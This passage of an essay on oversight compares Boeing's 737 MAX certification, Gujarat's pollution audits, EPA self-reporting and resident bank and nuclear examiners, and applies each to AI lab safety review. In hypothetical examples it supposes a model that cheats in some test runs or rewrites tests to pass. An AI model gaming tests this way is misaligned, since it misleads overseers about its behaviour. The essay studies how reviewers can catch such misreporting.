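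NASA did not initially classify the flight as a mishap. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter quoted by EarthSky that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced this decision, although the cost was 100 times the threshold for the most serious class of mishap. That class requires an independent investigation, but NASA did not apply it until February 2026. The label NASA first chose allowed the programme to begin by investigating itself.

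## Boeing's 737 MAX and reviewers employed by the manufacturer

Boeing, which also built Starliner, employs most of the people who check its airliner designs for the US government. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to act as embedded reviewers, who decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the safety rules. The FAA relied heavily on these reviewers when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

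Flight-control software called MCAS was central to both crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's permission.

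### How Boeing's employees act for the regulator

Democratic congressional staff investigated the aircraft for 18 months and published their findings in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". However, much of it is based on Boeing's emails and on earlier reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international team of regulators.

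The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and others working as consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, it instead authorises whole companies, and experienced ones can appoint their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500. Its managers and advisers stood between these representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that the experts had fewer questions to answer.

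The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. A manufacturer's engineers also know their product in more detail than a visiting official can, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. Flying has been very safe under delegation, with only one passenger death on US airlines from 2010 to 2018, though much of that safety may be due to better training and technology.

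The FAA meant to delegate the review of routine designs and have its own staff review new or safety-critical ones. On the MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It initially kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed approval of both to Boeing in the last months before certification.

### The price of a training decision

Two separate FAA groups made decisions about the MAX. One decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the previous 737 would need before flying it.

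Boeing wanted this training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Training in a full flight simulator would have required airlines to pay for simulators costing millions of dollars and take pilots off flights, giving them less reason to choose the MAX over a rival aircraft. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training.

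The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) puts Boeing's saving from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million, based on the company's own estimate. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who led the team that supplied information to the training group, wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall squarely on him. Both kinds of loss in the disclosure inequality, from the reviewer's decision and from blame, therefore gave Boeing's side a reason to understate any change that pilots might need to learn about.

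### What each part of the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in a sharp turn that an airliner would not normally make. Its test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly when close to a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to almost the aircraft's whole speed range and raised the furthest it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The two groups at the FAA did not hear the same things about the software:

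| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not share the result |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | Early briefings describe it that way |
| June 2015 | The chief technical pilot and colleagues brief the training group | The group hears that MCAS works only in high-speed turns, which is still true |
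| March 2016 | Managers approve the expansion of MCAS; hours later, the chief technical pilot asks to leave MCAS out of the manual | The training group agrees, unaware of the expansion; some airworthiness staff learn of it through flight tests |
| August 2016 | The chief technical pilot congratulates colleagues on the training decision | The training group provisionally chooses Level B |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot notices MCAS working at low speed in a simulator | The training group still does not know |
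| July 2017 | Boeing has sent airlines draft training materials that omit MCAS | The training group confirms Level B in a report that omits MCAS |
| After October 2018 | The first MAX has crashed | The training group learns of the expansion |

After the simulator session, the chief technical pilot told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that the two men then deliberately kept the expansion from the training group. By Boeing's account, when a member of the group asked the chief technical pilot about the session, he did not mention the expansion. He also twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report because it operated outside normal flight.

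Five days before the session, he had discussed another possible change to the flight controls. He wrote that telling the regulators about a new difference "would be a huge threat to that differences training determination". This is unusually direct evidence that a reviewer's power can discourage disclosure, because the people responsible for informing the training group knew what it could decide and wrote down why they didn't want to give it a reason to reconsider.

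The reviewer's power can't be the whole explanation, though. The FAA's airworthiness staff could have kept the MAX from flying, and Boeing told some of them about the expansion. FAA pilots were going to fly the aircraft with the new version of MCAS, so Boeing could hardly have hidden it from them. The training group depended on Boeing's technical pilots for its information, so it was much less likely to discover a concealed change. The expansion also helped the MAX pass its airworthiness tests, whereas it could only make the training decision worse for Boeing. But different teams at Boeing dealt with the two groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

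Boeing's technical pilots may not have deliberately concealed anything before November 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew that MCAS had been expanded when he asked to remove it from the manual. The FAA's test pilots knew about the expansion later that year but did not tell the training group. A shared record of design changes might have fixed that, but giving either group more power would not have.

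Prosecutors charged the chief technical pilot with fraud in 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The jury considered only charges that he defrauded Boeing's airline customers, so the verdict does not establish exactly what he kept from the FAA. Given the acquittal, though, the company's admissions do not prove that he committed a crime.

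The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not widespread at Boeing and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House committee, which looked at a longer period and at more than fraud, described a "culture of concealment". They could both be right, because a company can discourage employees from reporting problems without any manager ordering them to hide anything.

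Boeing's fine was $243.6 million, exactly what it had saved. A company that expects to pay back only what it gained, and only if caught, has little financial reason to be honest. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of those killed, bringing the total to about ten times the saving. But these payments followed two crashes, and in November 2016 an employee who thought MCAS was harmless would have seen little chance of any such loss.

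### Representatives who kept concerns inside Boeing

The training group, which was part of the government, failed because it lacked information. Boeing's authorised representatives were close enough to the work to see some of the dangers, but they did not report them to the regulator they represented.

In December 2015, a representative asked by email whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS misbehave. In 2016, after a test pilot had struggled to keep the aircraft balanced, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing made minor adjustments in response to the second concern, but the representatives did not report either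 concern to the FAA.

These questions are also evidence in favour of delegation. Boeing's representatives identified two of the most important weaknesses in MCAS more than two years before the first crash, and an FAA engineer overseeing several aircraft programmes might never have noticed them. The FAA needed a way to learn what the representatives knew, and removing them would have lost that knowledge.

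The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the concern about repeated activation among four cases in which representatives failed the FAA. The other three were:

- **The description of MCAS.** In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They planned to keep using its name internally but describe it externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A representative approved the plan.
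- **The slow reaction in the simulator.** At least four representatives knew that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. Federal guidelines assumed four. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- **A warning that didn't work.** The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In 2017, a representative knew that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft and that Boeing was still delivering them, but did not tell the FAA.

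Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided some of this information, but objected to how the company presented it. The international team found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups at the FAA in fragments, so staff did not see how important the system was. Boeing's descriptions of MCAS also gave reviewers little reason to look closer.

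Boeing had some evidence of why representatives might stay quiet. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two former heads of the MAX programme told investigators that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

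The survey shows that many representatives felt dependent on the company, but it does not show that fear caused the four failures. The percentages cover only those who replied, and frightened people could have been more or less likely to reply. In several of the cases, no rule required representatives to tell the FAA what they knew, and colleagues had explained the concerns away. Boeing's procedures also let representatives contact the FAA only to clarify technical requirements. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no violation of the rules.

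Some of the engineers whom the FAA used to appoint also worked for manufacturers, so being on Boeing's payroll was not new. One engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought that check had disappeared. A reviewer's loyalty may depend on who can appoint and remove her as well as on who pays her. Embedded reviewers employed by an outside body, such as METR's staff at OpenAI, are better protected on both counts, but they would still need a duty to report and someone to report to.

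Government employment did not guarantee independence at the FAA. The committee described two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, one concerning the MAX's rudder cables and the other lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason why employees didn't report safety issues, and 49% believed that nobody would address the concerns. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and 69% of those who did said they were comfortable reporting problems. Still, the committee called the result capture, meaning the regulator had drifted towards the interests of the company it regulated.

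### Reform and the return of delegation

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including possible failures of any system that operates the flight controls without a pilot's command. That would cover much of what Boeing's representatives knew about MCAS. The representatives a company chooses are still on its payroll, but the law requires the FAA to approve them and prohibits managers from interfering with their work.

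An expert panel required by the law reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over the company's safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a slightly smaller raise, because a manager can nearly always justify it on other grounds.

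The U.S. Department of Justice later determined that Boeing had breached its 2021 agreement with prosecutors by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In 2025 the department nevertheless agreed to drop the criminal case in return for further payments and improvements, and a judge dismissed it that November.

The FAA still delegates work to Boeing but has taken some of it back. In 2019 it began inspecting every new MAX itself before issuing the certificate that allows the individual aircraft to fly. In 2025 it renewed for three years Boeing's authority to act on its behalf. That September it began letting Boeing issue these certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA said the change would give its inspectors more time to watch how Boeing builds the aircraft.

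## Pollution inspections in Gujarat and the United States

Boeing's record can't show whether its representatives would have told the FAA more if someone else had chosen and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of that kind of change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the pollution from factories. Researchers randomly chose which plants got a new kind of audit, so any later difference between the two groups of plants was probably due to the audit.

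### Auditors who needed the plant's business

Under a 1996 court ruling, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute must send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator can close a plant that breaks the limits or have its electricity cut off. In the year before the trial began, about 10% of the audited plants in it had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

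Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and a proper one would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely read them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on them.

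The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers gave 233 of them a reformed audit, and the other 240 kept the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
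| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants with ordinary audits, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in each group.

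### Readings just under the limit

The limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary audits, 93% of the reported readings were within the limit, and 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors were apparently making up readings that met the limit but weren't low enough to look suspicious.

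Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the particulate readings in reformed audits were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't hired it. So the result can't be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the reformed audits.

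Auditors in the reformed system lost nothing by reporting high pollution, because the plant could neither dismiss them nor pay them less. When honesty carries no penalty, even a small risk of exposure can be enough to make lying a bad choice. This may explain why a one-in-five chance of a re-check had such an effect, even though the threshold for disclosure in the small model of a late review was 0.44.

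The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Re-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and higher pay without re-checks would give auditors no reason to do the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, although it began for every reformed audit at once. The trial lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors in a longer one.

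### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants with ordinary audits, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

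Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were threats of closure or orders to cut off power. For plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them.

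The regulator had the same power over both groups of plants, but false reports were common in one group and rare in the other. This is evidence against the idea that people will hide problems from any reviewer who can shut them down. In Gujarat, it mattered more whether the person reporting the problem depended on the plant.

However, the trial made auditors more candid, not the plants. In a given year, about 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit. Some had closed or weren't eligible, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the group assigned ordinary audits were avoiding them, even though plants could also be closed for failing to file. That behaviour does fit the hypothesis that a veto suppresses disclosure. An AI lab could likewise avoid a review by deciding that its new model is too similar to the last one to need a separate review.

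### Lower fines for firms that report themselves

A policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests the candour of firms more directly, because it asks them to report their own violations. The agency introduced this safe harbour, known as the Audit Policy, in 1995. A fine for breaking environmental law usually has two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back what the firm saved by not complying. Under the current terms, EPA waives the whole of the first part if the firm:

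- found the violation through a regular system of audits or compliance checks, and not through monitoring that the law already required;
- reported it within 21 days, before a regulator would probably have found it;
- corrected it, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent a repeat;
- cooperated with the agency.

A firm that found the violation another way can still have 75% of the first part of the penalty waived. The agency can collect the second part in either case. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify for the waiver.

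The 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred. Under such a rule, the engineer whose model cheated in 6 of 300 runs could spend ten days on a repair, but she would have to report the runs even if the repair worked.

*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that lower penalties for self-reporting can increase the harm to society, because they make misconduct more profitable.

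### Whether inspections prompt confessions

Nearly 28,000 facilities reported their own violations to the agency between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities and those the agency had singled out for closer scrutiny were also more likely to do so.

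If fear of a regulator mainly made firms secretive, we would expect the opposite results. In the disclosure inequality, an inspection raises *q*, the chance that a hidden problem surfaces, without worsening the consequences of admitting it. A veto can raise *q* and also worsen those consequences. These results suggest that a board could get more disclosure by checking more often, but they don't show what would happen if it gained the power to block a release.

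These inspections weren't randomly assigned, so regulators may have chosen facilities they already suspected, which would have had more to report. An inspection could also teach managers about a rule they had unknowingly broken. In either case, disclosures would follow inspections even if managers weren't worried about getting caught.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to report themselves. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used it and had been caught breaking environmental law. But inspections are one of the main ways to catch violators, so the comparison group probably included many companies that had been under close scrutiny, which could have hidden a real effect. I think Short and Toffel's finding is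 more plausible than this null result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

Whether firms report problems may depend on the kind of legal protection they get. Short and Toffel found some evidence that firms reported more in states that granted immunity from penalties, but no evidence that they reported more in states that kept audit documents out of court. In Denmark, by contrast, pilots' reports halved once outsiders could read them. Pilots report as individuals, so they may have more to fear from publicity than companies do.

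### Mostly paperwork

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of their seriousness. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that firms reported under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of those the agency found. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one the agency handled in its own administrative proceedings.

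In one case, the telephone company GTE reported 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The agency waived $2.38 million and collected $52,264, the amount GTE had saved by not complying.

The structure of the fine may explain why firms report such cases. Let *g* be the share of a fine *F* that the agency waives, and *q* the chance that it would find the violation by itself. Reporting costs the firm *F*(1 − *g*), and silence costs it *qF* on average, so reporting pays when

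*q* > 1 − *g*

The agency waived about 98% of GTE's fine, so reporting made financial sense if the chance of getting caught was above about 2%. A firm that has saved a lot of money by not installing a filter might have only half its fine waived, so reporting would make financial sense only if it expected a more than 50% chance of getting caught. The total size of the fine doesn't affect these thresholds.

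A lab that offers its staff a safe harbour could have the same problem, because it can promise not to blame them but can't avoid the delay that a repair requires. Engineers would then mostly report problems that are quick to fix. The board would see more disclosures without hearing about the problems most likely to stop a release.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered whether firms report trivial violations to draw attention away from serious ones, but they couldn't tell from their data. Other explanations are more innocent. Missing paperwork may be easier to find than a leak, and a firm that admits to illegal emissions may face private lawsuits. The policy's conditions probably contribute too, since they exclude violations that cause serious harm or that legally required monitoring detects. The agency's inspectors concentrate on emissions, so we would expect their cases to be more serious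 even if firms hid nothing.

The agency acknowledged in 2008 that many of the reported violations were minor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. It responded partly by encouraging companies to audit facilities they had recently bought. A new owner can report the previous owner's violations without admitting to misconduct.

### Whether firms that confess improve

Even minor disclosures could be useful if they identify firms that are serious about following the rules. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. They also found that regulators had moved enforcement away from firms that reported themselves, and the improvement suggests that these firms deserved the reduced scrutiny.

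Toffel and Short were more cautious in the 2008 working version of the study. They found strong evidence of fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution among facilities with good compliance records, but no such evidence among those with worse records. A firm that already meant to improve may also have been more likely to report itself, in which case the reporting didn't cause the improvement.

If regulators inspect firms less after they confess to violations, a firm hiding a serious violation has a reason to confess to a minor one. A safety board would create the same incentive if it relaxed its checks on a team because it had reported many problems. Short's research on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, suggests that regulators should keep monitoring firms that confess. Firms that had promised to police themselves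 were more likely to do so when regulators watched them than when regulators warned them.

### Re-checking a model

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and because the law sets a limit on pollution. Model misbehaviour is often harder to measure. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, a second tester who repeats an engineer's 300 runs would usually find between 2 and 11 cases, with the variation due to chance. A board could not fairly accuse the engineer of lying because she counted 6 cases and the tester counted 11. With 3,000 runs, the tester would usually find between 45 and 75 cases, or 1.5% to 2.5%, a range narrow enough to expose a seriously false figure. Pollution readings also vary by chance, so the researchers averaged each auditor's errors over several pollutants before setting the bonus.

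The tester and the engineer would also have to agree on what counts as cheating, because a model that rewrites a test might be evading the task or correcting a faulty test. For a familiar kind of misbehaviour, they could agree on a definition in advance and then re-check for it, much as the colleges re-checked chimneys.

However, a re-check can only test an answer that someone has given. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. But if nobody has asked the engineer how often her model rewrites tests, there is no figure to re-check, and the board will learn about the six runs only if she mentions them.

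## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

A resident examiner works on site every day, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who visited each plant three times a year. Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access and has compared them to resident bank examiners. Governments have stationed resident examiners in large banks and nuclear power plants for decades, with legal powers that METR does not have.

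### Who the residents are

The Treasury's Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examine American banks. National banks generally get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) describes how the largest banks have examiners who work there full time under an examiner-in-charge.

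The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Its rules require the plant to give them an office and the same access as regular employees. Staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector is coming.

| | Resident bank examiner | Resident nuclear inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | OCC or another bank regulator | NRC |
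| May see | All of the bank's affairs; may question staff under oath | Any part of the plant, without notice, and its records |
| May do alone | Demand that the bank correct a weakness | Report violations and safety findings |
| Agency may order | An end to a practice; fines; loss of deposit insurance | An immediate shutdown; fines; loss of the licence |
| Published | Formal orders, but not examination reports or ratings | Most inspection reports |
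| Time at one site | Rotates periodically; the OCC announced a five-year schedule in 2014 | Up to seven years |

Banks and nuclear plants pay fees that fund much of the examiners' work, but they can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees after a bad report. A bank can, however, switch regulators by changing its charter.

### Examiners who held back

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed the danger in the banks it supervised. He interviewed dozens of employees in 2009. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that he found the New York Fed too deferential to banks and its examiners afraid to contradict their bosses. Those bosses often weakened examiners' findings by forcing a consensus. An examiner could therefore find a problem that senior officials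 never heard about.

Beim recommended hiring examiners who were unafraid to speak up. In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her seven months later.

In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts from recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed bank examiner, had secretly made at work. In some, her colleagues discuss a deal in which Goldman Sachs temporarily held shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet its capital requirements. The senior New York Fed official stationed at Goldman thought the deal was legal but shady, yet he raised it only gently when he met with the bank. Afterwards, a colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals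 in future.

Here the reviewers themselves feared that a tough reviewer would be told less. The worry of the examiner's colleague had some basis, even though the agency could legally demand the information, because that right is of little use to an examiner who doesn't know what to ask.

Segarra said the New York Fed fired her because she would not change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it fired her for poor performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding which account was true. The recordings cover one team, and journalists chose the excerpts. However, the opening statement in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-570* refers to troubling reports from former employees about more than one examination team.

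In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough to get the bank to fix those they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for this risk when it failed.

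According to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023), the review also found that supervisors were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers when they saw problems growing. Because supervisors knew about the problems and acted slowly, the bank had little need to hide anything from them, and more candour from its staff would probably not have saved it.

### Moving examiners around

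A resident examiner who spends years with the same bankers may come to see things as they do. In 2013, international regulators whom the OCC had invited to review its work recommended that it move its residents to a central office, particularly those who had been at one bank for over five years. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* also reports a concern that examiners who see only one bank may miss problems common to many.

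The OCC compromised by deciding to keep fewer resident examiners and rotate those who remained every five years, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*. It would also reassign top experts to reviews of risks across the industry, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. At the time, the OCC had about 620 examiners for its large banks.

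Rotation means a new examiner has to learn a complicated bank from scratch and may rely on its staff to explain it. It also doesn't address timid managers at the agency, who were the main problem Beim described.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made nine recommendations to the OCC in *Large Bank Supervision* for managing the risk of capture, including checks for conflicts of interest and better records of how examiners reach their decisions. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three. In Segarra's case, a record of who changed a finding and why might have settled the argument over her dismissal.

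### Whether strict examiners get more accurate accounts

Every quarter, American banks file a "call report" on their finances. A bank that expects borrowers to default should set money aside for the losses, which lowers its reported profit. Managers have some discretion over the amount, and a bank in trouble has a reason to set aside too little, because regulators restrict banks that run short of capital.

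Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, compared the original and corrected versions of 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998. Examinations often led banks to restate their results to show more financial difficulty. This happened even at highly rated banks, where problems were only starting to appear.

Banks might correct their reports around an examination for other reasons, so it helps to compare strict examiners with lenient ones. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) found that federal regulators lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal regulator was in charge.

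In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) measured how lenient each state's regulator was by comparing state and federal ratings of the same banks. They then examined corrections to commercial banks' reports from 2001 to 2010, focusing on errors that had inflated a bank's capital. Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that banks with a stricter state regulator were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income. The effect grew stronger in 2007, when the housing crisis was just becoming visible, and weakened after 2008, perhaps because lenient regulators had also become more watchful. Strict regulators therefore seem to have had the most effect while the problems were still easy to deny.

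*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. Banks were slightly more likely to correct an earlier report in the two months before an examination, and much more likely to do so in the month of the examination and just after it. Where federal and state examiners took turns, the jump was larger after federal examinations.

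Among banks within a year of failure, 30% lowered their reported capital in the quarter after an examination, while 2% raised it. In some failing banks, corrections after examinations accounted for up to half of the fall in capital over the last five years before failure.

Bankers know the date of an examination well in advance, so the small rise in corrections beforehand may be managers fixing errors before an examiner finds them. Most corrections came only after the examiner arrived, which suggests that examiners extracted far more than banks volunteered. None of these studies measured what bankers chose to mention in conversation, so bankers might have confided less in strict examiners even though the accounts ended up better.

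Correia and colleagues also used the rotation as a natural experiment. When the 2008 crisis began, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. Regulators were short of staff and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a strict examiner at the start led to strict supervision for the rest of the crisis. Banks under stricter supervision recognised more losses and paid less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed.

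The extra failures result partly from the supervisors' decisions, because it is usually regulators who close a failing bank. They closed strictly supervised banks about a year sooner, and the insurance fund's losses on them were about 9% lower relative to the banks' assets. But these banks also lent less during the crisis, including to businesses whose loans were relatively safe. An AI lab's review board faces a similar trade-off because it may block a model that would have been harmless.

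Losses came to light under examiners whose findings could lead to a bank's closure, which counts against the view that a powerful reviewer must end up knowing less. However, bank examiners can read the loan files, whereas a safety board may have nothing to read if nobody wrote down the six runs. The evidence also comes mostly from smaller banks. Correia and colleagues excluded banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so their experiment covers visiting examiners rather than the resident examiners in the stories of capture.

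### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

In September 1983, the regional regulator of savings and loan associations (lenders that specialise in mortgages) moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas for reasons unrelated to the lenders' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 staff in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed with the regulator worked in the field, and they shared responsibility for almost 500 lenders in five states.

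The rules had not changed, but normal supervision did not return for about two years. Lenders in the region increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of assets relative to similar lenders elsewhere. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them failed, and the authorities took longer to close the insolvent ones. Commercial banks in the same states, which had a different regulator, showed no such pattern. According to the 2017 version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper, the extra risk-taking stopped once emergency staff arrived from other parts of the country.

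At that time, separate employees called examiners checked the lenders' books. They could not demand corrections or judge what a loan was worth, and communication between them and the supervisors was poor. Most of the people who resigned were supervisory staff, who had the power to act on what examiners found. But the move also disrupted the examiners' work, and the number of examinations fell sharply, so the study can't separate the effect of losing power from the effect of losing information. It therefore doesn't establish that fact-finders without power can't restrain anyone.

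### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2001, the NRC learned that nozzles on top of some reactors were cracking and could leak cooling water containing boric acid. It asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

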